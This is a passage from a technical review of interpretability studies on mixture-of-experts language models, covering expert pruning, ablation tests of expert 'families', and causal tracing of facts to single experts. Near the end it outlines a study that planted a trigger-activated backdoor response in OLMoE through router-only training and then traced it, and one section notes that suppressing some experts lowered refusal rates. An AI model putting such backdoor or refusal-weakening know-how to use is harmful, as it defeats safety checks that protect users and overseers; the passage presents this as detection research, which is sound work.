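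Engmann and colleagues conclude that the test was sensitive enough and that the four statistics do fail. However, the accepted control differed little from the rejected Qwen result, which was almost as large, at 0.222. On the second test, the Qwen result had a *p*-value of 0.036 and the control had one of 0.019, which also misses the control's corrected threshold of 0.01. Applying the corrected thresholds to both tests would reject both results, while using an ordinary 5% threshold for the second test would accept both.

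#### Harm to a few tokens

Removing several experts at once gave a clearer result. In the early and middle layers of OLMoE, removing seven of a token's eight active experts raised the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) by at most 0.08. In the last layer, removing two raised it by 0.16 and removing seven by 0.43.

Even in the last layer, the median rise in NLL was below 0.02. Most of the harm came from a small minority of tokens. At the worst 5% of positions, NLL rose by at least 2.63, so the probability of the actual next token fell by a factor of about 14 or more. An expert that looks dispensable on average could therefore still determine a few tokens, and a single wrong digit changes the answer to a multiplication.

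### Why frequency can still guide pruning

People who prune models report better results when they use how often the router selects each expert to decide which ones to remove. According to *FN-Prune* (2026), this frequency predicts the damage from removing an expert well enough that quality declines smoothly under moderate pruning.

The two findings are compatible because one concerns an expert's effect over a whole text and the other its effect at a single token. Suppose expert A runs on 20% of tokens and removing it raises NLL by 0.01 on each of them, while expert B runs on 1% of tokens and removing it raises NLL by 0.02 on each. Averaged over all tokens in the text, removing A raises NLL by 0.002 and removing B raises it by 0.0002. Ranking the experts by frequency correctly puts A first, since removing it has ten times the effect overall, although removing B has twice the effect on each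 token where it runs. Engmann and colleagues compared experts at the same token, where running more often gives an expert no advantage.

They attribute the success of pruning to early layers having so much redundancy that almost any choice of experts is harmless. That seems too strong. Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, pruned every layer of two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, and found that choosing the experts at random made both collapse. When experts are removed from one layer at one token, all the other layers can compensate, but deleting experts throughout the model leaves no layer intact to do so. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) adds that the common pruning scores measure each expert alone, without its interactions with other experts.

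Frequency of use is also a very poor guide to how much some experts matter. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing three "super experts" from the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 89.6% to 42.4%. Removing random experts instead left accuracy at about 89.8%. In DeepSeek-R1, removing ten super experts cut accuracy on the harder MATH-500 problems from 97.6% to 4.0%.

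These "super experts" occasionally produce extremely large outputs, which create enormous values in the hidden states of almost all later layers. The model relies on these values to form attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning, and the sinks collapse when the super experts are removed. Su and colleagues found the same super experts whether they used web text, Chinese exam questions, mathematics or code.

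A map of lift won't necessarily highlight experts that have the same role in every kind of text. A ranking by frequency can miss them too. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) lists super experts that frequency-based pruning deleted, and reports that two Qwen variants collapsed when this pruning removed half of their experts. The audit by Engmann and colleagues tested layers 1, 7, 13, 20 and 26 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so it was very unlikely to find that model's super experts, which are in layers 3 and 4.

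### Domain experts and driver experts

Another approach is to find important experts by intervening from the start. *What Gets Activated* distinguishes domain experts, which the router selects more often for one kind of text, from driver experts, which have a strong effect on the output. The study tests Mixtral-8x7B, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen1.5-MoE on recognising emotions in television dialogue, answering MMLU's exam questions, and solving GSM8K problems.

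An expert's domain score combines *A*, the share of the domain's inputs that activate it, with *H*, which measures how uncertain the router is about it:

$$S = (1 - H) \, A, \qquad H = \text{average of } -p \ln p$$

where *p* is the gate weight. The score sounds like a measure of specialisation but mostly measures frequency. The quantity −*p* ln *p* never exceeds 0.37, so the first factor stays between 0.63 and 1, while *A* can vary from 0 to 1. The score also uses one domain at a time. An expert that is equally busy on everything would have a high score in all three domains, although lift would correctly show no preference.

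To find driver experts, the study changes an expert's router score by one unit and measures how far the next-token distribution moves, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This differs from removing the expert. In the layer with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, where two experts run, adding 1 to the first score only raises that expert's gate weight from 0.73 to 0.88. Adding 1 to the third score makes expert 3 replace expert 2. An expert near the cut-off may appear influential because of the expert it displaces.

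The study then multiplied the scores of whole groups of experts by factors such as 1.2 or 0.8. The effects on accuracy in mathematics were:

| Model | Unchanged | Domain experts raised / lowered | Driver experts raised / lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 80.1% | 82.1% / 78.1% | 82.1% / 75.2% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 84.6% | 86.8% / 81.3% | 86.8% / 75.8% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 81.2% | 81.6% / 80.4% | 81.6% / 75.0% |

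Lowering the driver experts did more harm than lowering the domain experts in all three models. The same was true for recognising emotions, but on MMLU, lowering the domain experts did more harm in DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen1.5-MoE. This suggests that an expert's influence on the output is partly separate from its popularity in a domain.

The main weakness is that the comparisons are with the unchanged model and a retrained router, not with a random group of equal size, so it is unclear how much of the harm came from disturbing the router at all. Some figures may also be wrong. Raising either group gave results identical to four decimal places in all three models, but lowering them gave different results. This suggests that the groups contain different experts and that one set of figures may be a copying error. The baseline for Mixtral is also far above the 57.3% that Su and colleagues report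 on the same benchmark, though different prompts could explain part of the gap.

### Counts and gradients in Mixtral

In *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, Siddiky (2026) ranked Mixtral's 256 experts (8 in each of 32 layers) first by how often the router selected each one, and then by gradients, which measure how much the model's loss would change if the router's weights for an expert changed slightly.

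It took about 175 experts to account for 80% of the total selection score, not far below the 205 needed if all experts were used equally. It took only about 93 to account for 80% of the gradient score. The top experts by selection and by gradient also came from different parts of the model. The ten experts selected most on ten benign prompts and the ten selected most on ten harmful prompts had three in common, all in layers 8 to 14. The top ten by gradient for the same two sets of prompts had eight in common, all in layers 28 to 31.

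Part of this contrast comes from the calculation. Siddiky scaled the counts so that every layer had the same total, but didn't scale the gradients, so a single layer could dominate them. Comparing experts within a layer avoids this problem. On average, selections were spread as if the router used 6.7 to 6.9 of the 8 experts equally, while the equivalent figure for gradients was roughly 4.5 to 5.9 in most layers and about 3 in the last. Gradients therefore concentrate on fewer experts, but the difference is smaller than the totals suggest, and it was measured on 20 prompts. Suppressing a few experts chosen by either method also made the model refuse somewhat less often.

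These results mostly agree with the audit. All three studies found that how often an expert runs is a poor predictor of the effect of interfering with it. The audit tested statistics collected without intervening, whereas *What Gets Activated* selects driver experts by their measured effect, so the audit doesn't contradict the existence of driver experts.

The studies differ on which layers show the largest effects. *What Gets Activated* reports that causal effects peak around layers 8 to 12, while Siddiky's gradients peak in the last layer. Both studies include Mixtral, so the choice of model can't fully explain the difference. *What Gets Activated* measured the effect of a fixed change to the router's scores, and Siddiky measured how sensitive the loss is to a tiny change in the router's weights, so neither result shows what happens when an expert is removed.

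None of these three studies tested lift, the statistic that most directly marks a region on an atlas. The audit used one collection of Wikipedia text, so it couldn't compare an expert's share on one kind of text with its share on another.

### Does removing a family harm only its own kind of text?

Salomone and colleagues used lift to choose six families of 16 experts in Command A+, which has 218 billion parameters, 25 billion of them active for each token. They settled on the families before removing any, then removed one family at a time by barring the router from selecting its experts. They confirmed that the barred experts went from thousands of selections to none.

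A family had to pass two tests to count as a module:

1. The harm to its own kind of text had to exceed a band set by removing random sets of 16 experts. The band was the average harm from about ten such sets plus two standard deviations.
2. The worst harm elsewhere had to be at most a third of the harm to its own kind of text. The main results compare languages with other languages and abilities with other abilities.

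Salomone and colleagues applied a looser and a stricter version of these conditions. The looser version used the measured values directly. The stricter version accounted for uncertainty with 95% intervals, computed by repeatedly resampling the test items. The lower end of the interval for the intended harm had to exceed the random band, and the upper end for the worst side effect had to be less than a third of that lower end.

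They also used four measures of harm. These were accuracy on tasks, the NLL of the problem text, the NLL of a correct solution, and the NLL of ordinary text in each language. For the language measure they used two collections, passages from FLoRes-200 and independent Wikipedia articles. The main results below give the rise in NLL per family, with Wikipedia as the source for the languages:

| Family removed | Harm to its own kind | Random band | Worst harm elsewhere | Ratio of the two harms | Looser rule | Stricter rule |
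|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.24 | Pass | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.33 | Pass, by 0.002 | Fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.59 | Fail | Fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 0.22 | Pass | Fail |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 0.35 | Fail, by 0.009 | Fail |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | – | Fail | Fail |

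Three families therefore passed the looser rule, and only Arabic passed the stricter one. The count of three isn't very meaningful, because Spanish and code are very close to the boundary, on opposite sides.

Removing the Arabic family raised the model's perplexity on Arabic from 8.2 to 49. Perplexity is the exponential of the average NLL, so the 1.80 rise in NLL multiplied it by about six. A rise of 0.64, at the top of the random band, would nearly double it. This is strong evidence that the Arabic family matters for Arabic text. It is weaker evidence that the family matters for the model's answers, because Salomone and colleagues couldn't measure the effect on Arabic comprehension questions, where the model's accuracy was too close to the maximum.

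The random sets matched the families in number but not in routing mass, which probably exaggerates the importance of every family to some degree.

For every family except general reasoning, removing its experts hurt the model's performance on that family's kind of text by more than the range seen when random experts were removed. Those experts were important by this standard. The dispute is over selectivity, meaning whether removing them hurts performance on their own kind of text more than on other kinds.

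Salomone and colleagues also say that lift loosely tracks importance, because mathematics and Arabic have the highest lift and the strongest effects. But in their own results, mathematics has a smaller effect (0.37) than Spanish, Chinese and code. Heavy use across all kinds of text doesn't make experts indispensable either. Removing up to 32 of the experts most shared across kinds of text lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by only about 11 percentage points, the same drop as removing the 16 mathematics experts.

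#### Why mathematics changes verdict

The mathematics family looks slightly more selective than the Arabic one by NLL, with a ratio of 0.22 against 0.24. It fails the stricter rule because its effects are small relative to their uncertainty. The lower end of its interval is 0.33, so to pass, the upper end of the interval for its side effect would have to be below 0.11, and the measured side effect is already 0.08.

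The result was different for accuracy. Removing the family lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on MATH-500 and by 11 points on MMLU-Pro, the test of general reasoning. The unintended drop on MMLU-Pro was about 69% of the intended drop on MATH-500, twice the rule's limit.

Salomone and colleagues attribute this to how much reasoning each measure requires. The model may have to work through several steps to answer an exam question, and damage to experts that help with reasoning can cause an error at any step. Measuring the NLL of a short correct answer does not require those steps. If mathematics and general questions depend on the same reasoning steps, only the exam questions would reveal it.

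This is plausible, but the accuracy figures come from too few questions to establish it. The 16-point fall in mathematics is a net loss of four correct answers on 25 problems, and the 11-point fall on the general questions is a loss of about nine on 80. If the model had failed two more mathematics problems and three fewer general questions, the ratio would have been 0.31 and the family would have passed.

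Code shows the opposite pattern. Removing the family of code experts raised the NLL of programming problems by 1.29, the largest such effect for any ability, and that of mathematics problems by 0.62. Yet the model solved as many of 60 programming tasks as before. The code experts clearly help the model process code, but 60 tasks are too few to tell whether it needs them to write working programs.

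Jha found a similar gap between likelihood and performance in another model. When Qwen3.6 kept a quarter of its experts, its perplexity on code was lower than when it kept 37.5% (5.45 compared with 5.89), but its success rate on programming problems was about seven percentage points lower. One pruned model in the same study had better perplexity than the original, but its success rate was 58 points lower. A map that predicts changes in NLL may therefore fail to predict changes in answers.

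#### Controls and limits

A method might find few modules because it is bad at detecting them. To check for this, Salomone and colleagues ran their analysis on Qwen3-30B-A3B, for which *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) had reported separate groups of experts for languages and for tasks. They found the same pattern, with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.60 between the sets of top experts for two languages and 0.19 between those for a language and a task. The separation was weaker in Command A+, where the overlap was 0.49 between languages and 0.40 between a language and an ability. These sets of top experts can't be the lift-based families, because the Arabic and Spanish families barely overlap.

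The control shows that the mapping method can find separate regions where they exist. But its reported result is about overlap in routing, not the effects of removal, so it doesn't show that the removal test would detect a selective module in Qwen3. There was also no negative control, such as a model without modules or a set of made-up labels, to measure how often the method finds modules that aren't there.

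Compression was another possible explanation. The main experiments used a version of Command A+ that stores its experts' parameters in 4 bits, and this rounding might have blurred the differences between experts. Salomone and colleagues repeated the experiments with the uncompressed 16-bit model. Arabic was again the only family to pass the stricter rule, with a rise of 1.81 against a random band of 0.69. Most other effects changed by only a few hundredths. Spanish had passed the looser rule by 0.002 and now failed it by 0.015, as one might expect of a family on the boundary.

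The accuracy tests were all limited to a single random seed and 25 to 80 questions. The random band comes from only about ten sets, so its width is uncertain. Spanish passed by a wider margin on FLoRes-200 than on Wikipedia, and a third collection might change other verdicts. Only one family in one model survived, so the result doesn't show how common modules are in mixture-of-experts models generally.

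### Keeping a region instead of removing it

One can also test a region by removing every expert outside it. If the model can still do the task, the remaining experts are sufficient for it. This doesn't show that they are necessary, since the removed experts might also have been sufficient.

To test programming, Jha deleted half of the 256 experts in each layer of Qwen3.6, keeping those with the strongest gate-weighted output on a collection that was 70% code. Perplexity rose by 2.1% on code and by 131% on general chat (about 0.02 and 0.84 in NLL). The pruned model solved 89.6% of the problems in one programming benchmark, up from 89.0%, but lost 4.5 percentage points on another. Pruning can therefore remove much of a model's general ability while preserving most of its programming ability.

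However, lift is a poor guide to which experts to keep. Jha tried a similar score, dividing an expert's contribution on code by its contribution on general text, and found that quality fell as this ratio replaced the size of the contribution in the ranking. Suppose one expert contributes 0.9 on code and 1.0 on chat, and another contributes 0.03 on code and 0.01 on chat. Ranking by the ratio would keep the second, which is specific to code but does little, and discard the first, which code depends on heavily. An atlas of lift highlights the experts chosen unusually often for a subject, but much of what the subject needs comes from experts that other text uses too.

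Even an expert's routing mass does not reliably indicate how much its removal matters. On Gemma, ranking experts by routing mass worked best, beating the gate-weighted ranking by 12.8 percentage points. On Qwen3.6, the gate-weighted ranking was better, and performance under the routing-mass ranking collapsed with heavier pruning.

#### A model trained to have regions

*EMO* describes a model whose training encourages experts to form usable groups. Tokens in the same document usually concern the same subject, so the training procedure gives each document a pool of experts and makes all its tokens choose from that pool. It first averages the router's probabilities over the document's *T* tokens,

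$$\bar{p}_j = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{t,j}$$

and keeps the *d* experts with the highest averages. Each token then selects its eight experts from those *d*. The procedure draws a new *d* at random for each document, anywhere from 8 to all 127 routed experts, so that the model learns to work with groups of different sizes. Nobody labels the documents by subject.

The comparison model has the same architecture and trained on the same trillion tokens without document pools. For each subject in MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the researchers ranked experts by average routing probability on a small set of examples and deleted the rest. The losses in accuracy, in percentage points, were approximately:

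| Experts kept | Trained with document pools | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 10 |
| 12.5% | 3 | 15 |

With all its experts, the ordinary model scores only 42.4% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%, so its losses are severe. Choosing experts at random quickly reduced both models' accuracy to the level of guessing, so the choice of experts clearly mattered. On GSM8K, according to The Decoder's *Researchers train AI model that hits near-full performance with just 12.5 percent*, the modular model scored 12.2% with 16 experts and 12.0% with all of them, while the ordinary model fell to 4.9% with half its experts.

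The two models' maps also differ. When the researchers grouped tokens by their routing, the ordinary model's groups corresponded to prepositions, definite articles and proper names, while the modular model's corresponded to subjects such as health, news reporting and US politics. Because the models differ only in how they were trained, this is good evidence that training can give a model subject-specific regions that it can use on their own.

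With all experts available, the modular model scored slightly higher than the ordinary one on MMLU but 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points lower on the other four sets of tests. The main experiments show only that the regions are sufficient, not that deleting the health experts would reduce accuracy on health questions and leave accuracy on others unchanged. Salomone and colleagues tested that kind of selectivity.

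### Which regions survive removal?

Salomone and colleagues suggest that languages form modules more easily than abilities do. Arabic has its own script and vocabulary, so a router can easily send Arabic tokens to particular experts. Mathematics, code and general reasoning would be harder to separate because they use some of the same computations.

Chinese doesn't fit this explanation. It also has a distinctive script and vocabulary, but removing its family of experts harmed English more than half as much as it harmed Chinese. One success among three languages can't establish a rule, and Salomone and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why Arabic is special.

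Layer depth might explain some of the differences. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* reports that removing language or task experts from every layer did substantial harm. Removing many of the language experts from only the middle layers did little harm, as did removing task experts from the early and late layers. A region might therefore be necessary in only some layers. Salomone and colleagues removed each family from all layers at once, so a family that failed their test could still contain a selective group in a few layers.

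The effect of removing an expert may depend more on how the model was trained than on the subject. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* tested an experimental model with a router designed to be readable. In one prompt about a patient with a serious diagnosis, removing a single expert from one layer cut the probability of "brain" as the next word from 15.6% to 3.9%. This is one of the study's strongest examples, so it doesn't represent a typical expert. In ordinary OLMoE, by contrast, removing most of a token's active experts from an early layer usually changed little.

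Researchers can also define a region by one question instead of a whole subject. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) finds the experts behind each answer by using questions that a model answers correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. Removing the experts found for a question disrupted the answer significantly more often than removing random ones. Removing experts found for a different question disrupted it only 2 to 3 percentage points more often than random removal, so the effect was largely specific to the question. However, the effect was far from reliable, and it was noticeably weaker when the model answered correctly in more than 80% of the languages.

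## Can a single expert be shown to carry an answer?

Removing an expert shows whether the model still works without it, but not how much of a particular answer came from it. In causal tracing, researchers first spoil the answer, then put back internal values one at a time to find which ones restore it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method on GPT-2 XL, a dense model with 1.5 billion parameters.

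### Causal tracing step by step

Tracing one fact takes three runs of the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". Software saves the hidden state of every token at every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, software adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses information about the subject, and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
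3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but software copies one saved hidden state back into its original layer and position. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

If "Seattle" recovers in the restored run, the copied value contained information that the noise had destroyed and that the model can use to answer. This is the denoising form of activation patching, with noise in place of a second prompt.

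Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only a feed-forward output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for an attention output. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject. In a mixture-of-experts model, experts replace those networks, which raises the question of whether a single expert could recall a fact.

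### How to measure a rescue

Later work often compares the right answer with one chosen wrong answer, called the foil. Write ℓ for the score the model gives a token before it converts scores to probabilities. The preference for the right answer, and the share of a lost preference that a restoration rescues, are

$$\Delta = \ell(\text{right}) - \ell(\text{foil}) \qquad\qquad \text{rescued share} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{restored}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

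The top half of the fraction is the raw rescue, measured in points of score.

For the prompt "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", the right answer is "Virginia" and the foil is "Milan". Suppose "Virginia" leads by 5 points in the clean run and trails by 1 in the corrupted run, a loss of 6. If restoring one value gives "Virginia" a lead of 0.5, the raw rescue is 1.5 points and the rescued share is 25%. "Virginia" is then 148 times as likely as "Milan" in the clean run, 0.37 times as likely in the corrupted run, and 1.65 times as likely after the value is restored.

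### From a whole layer to one expert

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, applied this method to the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B. They used CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 facts from the 2022 work, each with a true answer and a false one used as the foil. They kept facts for which both answers are single tokens, the true answer leads the false one by at least 1 point, and the noise reduces that lead by at least 0.5. They stopped at 256 facts for each model and used half to choose a layer and an expert, and the other half to test the choice.

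They compared two kinds of patch, both applied at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. A layer patch copies the complete output of a mixture-of-experts layer from the clean run. An expert patch adds only the change in one expert's contribution,

$$\delta_j = g_j^{\text{clean}} f_j(h^{\text{clean}}) - g_j^{\text{noisy}} f_j(h^{\text{noisy}})$$

where the gate weight is zero in any run in which the router didn't select the expert.

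Suppose a layer runs experts 1 and 2 in the clean run but experts 1 and 3 in the corrupted run. Patching expert 1 replaces its corrupted contribution with its clean one. Patching expert 2 adds its missing contribution, and patching expert 3 removes a contribution that is absent from the clean run. All three patches together equal the layer patch, so a successful layer patch doesn't show whether the effect came mostly from one expert or from several.

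Lu and colleagues tried every layer on the first 128 facts and kept the one with the largest rescue. In that layer, they considered only experts that were active in the clean run on at least 64 of those facts, and chose the one with the highest average rescue. Without this minimum, an expert that was active on a single fact and happened to help a lot could have been chosen. They then measured specificity on the other 128 facts. Specificity is the chosen expert's rescue minus the average rescue from randomly drawn experts that the router had also selected for the same prompt.

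| On the 128 test facts | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen expert | Layer 44, expert 69 | Layer 19, expert 6 |
| Prompts on which it ran in the clean run | 116 | 83 |
| Raw rescue, whole layer | 0.901 | 0.457 |
| Raw rescue, chosen expert | 0.463 | 0.099 |
| Expert's rescue as a fraction of the layer's | 0.515 | 0.216 |
| Specificity | 0.400 | −0.175 |
| Specificity as a fraction of the layer's rescue | 0.444 | −0.383 |

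In Qwen3, one expert supplied about half of its layer's rescue and did much better than other active experts. In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than other active experts.

Expert 69 accounts for about half of the layer's rescue, but much less than half of the answer. The noise lowered Qwen3's preference by about 5.7 points on average. The whole layer restored about 16% of that loss, and expert 69 restored about 8%. The expert's share stayed at about 8% when Lu and colleagues varied the noise, even though the average loss ranged from 1.3 to 6.0 points.

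### Is expert 69 special?

Expert 69 might have helped only because the router gave it a large weight. To test this, Lu and colleagues compared it on each prompt with the active expert whose gate weight was closest. Expert 69 had a rescue of 0.513 on the prompts where it ran, compared with 0.054 for the matched experts.

The expert might also have added an unusually long vector, which could move the scores more regardless of its direction. When the longer vector in each pair was shortened to match the other, expert 69 rescued 0.239 and its counterparts 0.051. Its lead fell from 0.459 to 0.188, so vector length accounted for much of its advantage, but it still rescued almost five times as much as an equally long vector from another expert.

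Copying in expert 69's contribution from a different fact gave an average rescue of −0.032, so the patch was not a general boost to any answer. Most of the rescue (0.394 of 0.463 points) came from a higher score for the right answer, and the rest came from a lower score for the foil. Expert 69 was also the expert chosen in all 25 combinations of five ways to split the facts and five minimum numbers of prompts.

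Blocking an expert is a much stricter test when the result is compared with blocking another active expert, rather than one drawn from the whole layer. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* reports that blocking one expert cut the probability of words about time by 34%, while blocking a random expert had no effect. But that model selects at most 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer, so a random expert would almost never have been running. Blocking an idle expert can't show how much harm blocking an ordinary active one would do.

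Expert 69 seems to help mainly with places. Its average rescue was above 1 point for questions about countries, administrative regions, headquarters and places of work, but only 0.02 for genres and 0.04 for the positions that athletes play. These averages are only suggestive, since each comes from five to seven facts. The difference between kinds of question also matters for the test with other facts, because if those facts were paired at random, most of the copied contributions came from a different kind of question. Copying from one country question to another would better test whether the expert supplies the particular country or only a preference for countries.

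The expert's help was also neither unique nor decisive. On 53 of 115 prompts, restoring its contribution helped the right answer more than restoring any other active expert's, and its average rank was 2.9. Restoring its contribution never made the right answer the most likely next token.

The position of the patch also limits what it reveals about memory. In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found a surprising effect in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. They considered strong effects just before the answer unsurprising, since the model has to assemble its prediction there. The Qwen3 patch was at the last token of the prompt, in layer 44 of 48, so earlier layers could have already recalled the fact before Expert 69 converted it into the right word. Lu and colleagues say their experiment doesn't identify where the model stores knowledge.

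### Why Mixtral gave a different result

The negative result for Mixtral depends heavily on prompts where the chosen expert did not run. On the 83 prompts where it did, it trailed the other active expert by only 0.081, so the other 45 prompts account for about 70% of its total deficit. In a larger set of 256 test facts with looser rules for inclusion, specificity was −0.124, with a 95% interval from −0.270 to 0.014. There is good evidence that Mixtral's expert 6 isn't special, but weaker evidence that it is worse than a random active expert.

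Mixtral's two selected experts did better as a pair. Patching both restored 0.461 points, essentially as much as patching the whole layer. Random pairs from the layer restored 0.303 points less, but many included experts that ran in neither the clean nor the corrupted run, so patching those experts had no effect. A fairer comparison used only pairs of experts that had run in at least one of the two. On the 70 prompts with such alternative pairs, the selected pair's lead was smaller but still clear, at 0.176 points.

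One explanation is that Qwen3 divides each layer into 128 experts and Mixtral into eight, so Qwen3's experts can have narrower roles. Lu and colleagues suggest this but don't claim to have shown it. The models also differ in their training data, load balancing and tokenisers, and the filters kept different facts for each model.

Another possibility is that Mixtral's experts started out alike. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* tentatively infers that Mistral, the developer, created them by copying the feed-forward networks of its dense model. Experts that began as copies might keep similar abilities, so either expert in a pair could supply much of the same information. But some overlap seems to be normal. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* found substantial overlap between the directions experts use in six model designs. It also found that adding further selected experts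 improved next-token prediction in 24 of 39 comparisons, with the rest inconclusive, so overlapping experts aren't necessarily redundant.

The two results show that we can't generally infer that one expert in a layer holds a fact because the layer restores it. They don't show that Mixtral has no such expert, because the search covered only layer 19, and layer 21 rescued the test facts slightly more. A fact could also be spread over many neurons in several experts, in which case patching one expert at a time would restore only a small part of it.

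How often an expert ran was again a poor guide to its contribution. Expert 69 and Mixtral's expert 6 both ran on most of the factual prompts, but only expert 69's contribution stood out from those of the other active experts.

### Shared and routed experts

A routed expert may also depend on a shared expert, which an atlas of the router's selections leaves out. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* examined this in Qwen1.5-MoE, which has one large shared expert in each layer. The study covered 12 kinds of question, such as the capital of a country or the inside colour of a fruit, and compared Qwen1.5-MoE with OLMoE and Mixtral.

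Its attribution method assigns credit without changing the run. If *u* is the hidden state before the experts and *a* is the right answer, the importance of expert *j* is

$$I_j = \ln p\big(a \mid u + g_j f_j(u)\big) - \ln p(a \mid u)$$

where *p* is the probability obtained by converting the vector directly into a next-token prediction. If adding an expert's output raises that probability from 2% to 4%, the expert's importance is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The method applies the same calculation to single neurons.

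Of the 100 most important neurons in Qwen1.5-MoE, about 75 belonged to shared experts. The shared expert in each layer has 5,632 neurons, as many as the four selected routed experts together, so shared experts would have about 50 of the top 100 if these were spread evenly. Among the top 300 neurons, the routed experts' share rose from about 25% to 38%.

The study also ran Qwen1.5-MoE with only some of its experts:

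| Experts running | Right answer among the ten most likely tokens |
|---|---|
| Shared expert only | 3% |
| Highest-scoring routed expert only | 0% |
| Shared expert and second-ranked routed expert | 4% |
| Shared expert and highest-scoring routed expert | 82% |
| Shared expert and all four selected experts | 85% |

The shared expert and the top routed expert each failed alone but worked well together. The study proposes a "basic-refinement" division of labour, in which shared experts recognise that Canada is a country and routed experts link it to Ottawa. The table shows that the model needs both experts, but it doesn't show what each one contributes. The study's own neuron analysis also fits the proposal poorly. Recognising a country should help with both capitals and languages, yet fewer than 5% of the shared-expert neurons that were important for capitals were also important for languages.

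#### Blocking the most used experts

To test robustness, the study blocked the experts selected most often for each kind of question. It measured mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which scores each question as one divided by the right answer's position in the model's ranking of next tokens, then averages the scores. Right answers in positions 1, 2 and 4 give an MRR of (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 ≈ 0.58.

| Question | Model | None blocked | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
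|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| | OLMoE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| | Mixtral | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Language of a country | Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| | OLMoE | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| | Mixtral | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The abstract contrasts a 43% fall for capitals in Qwen1.5-MoE with a 76% fall in OLMoE, and attributes Qwen's robustness to its greater depth and shared experts. But the 76% is what OLMoE had left, so its fall was 24%, smaller than Qwen's. Of the 12 kinds of question, blocking ten experts harmed OLMoE more on seven and Qwen more on two, and neither model lost anything on the other three. OLMoE seems more fragile overall, though not on the abstract's example. The comparison also can't separate the effect of depth from that of shared experts, because Qwen1.5-MoE has more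 of both.

Blocking a single expert did little. Across all three models and all 12 kinds of question, the largest fall in MRR was 0.16, for the inside colour of fruit in OLMoE. According to the text, blocking one critical OLMoE expert, number 56 in layer 13, lowers MRR by 30%. But the results table shows no loss for capitals and a loss of 0.02 for birthplaces, the two kinds of question for which that expert ranks first. The published results also lack a comparison with blocking random experts.

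### A response with a known cause

These experiments have no known correct result to check against, because nobody knows which experts a natural answer depends on. *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* provides one by planting a response in OLMoE. The researchers froze the experts and trained router parameters so that inputs containing a trigger produced a target behaviour. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed the same.

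In every layer, they then masked the expert that the router selected unusually often on triggered inputs. The rate of the planted response fell from about 0.998 to about 0.23, averaged over eight training runs with different random seeds. Masking matched control experts had little effect. By masking one layer at a time and intervening on the experts' outputs, they traced most of the effect to one expert in layer 2.

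This is good evidence that the method works when there is something to find. Only router parameters had changed, so the new response had to depend on a change in routing, which a sound search should find. The remaining 23% suggests that other paths through the model could also produce the response.

But the same design makes the case unrepresentative of natural behaviour. Ordinary training adjusts the attention parts, the experts and the router together, and does not force an answer to depend on the router's choices. Here, training could change only the router's parameters, so it had to put the response into the routing. Finding the response there does not show how often natural answers depend on one expert.

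In OLMoE without the planted training, the trigger already led to the same expert, but that route did not control the output. An atlas would have highlighted the expert in both versions of the model, but the expert was a cause of the response only in the version with the planted training.

### From two answers to an answer distribution

A preference between two tokens determines only the ratio of their probabilities. A raw rescue of 0.463 points, the average for expert 69, multiplies the odds of the right answer against the foil by about 1.59. If the two answers each had a probability of 50%, the right one would rise to 61%. If each had 0.1% and other tokens had the rest, the right one could rise to about 0.16%, and 64 rollouts would almost certainly look the same as before. In the Qwen3 experiment, the right answer never became the most likely token, so always picking the most likely token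 would have produced no extra right answers.

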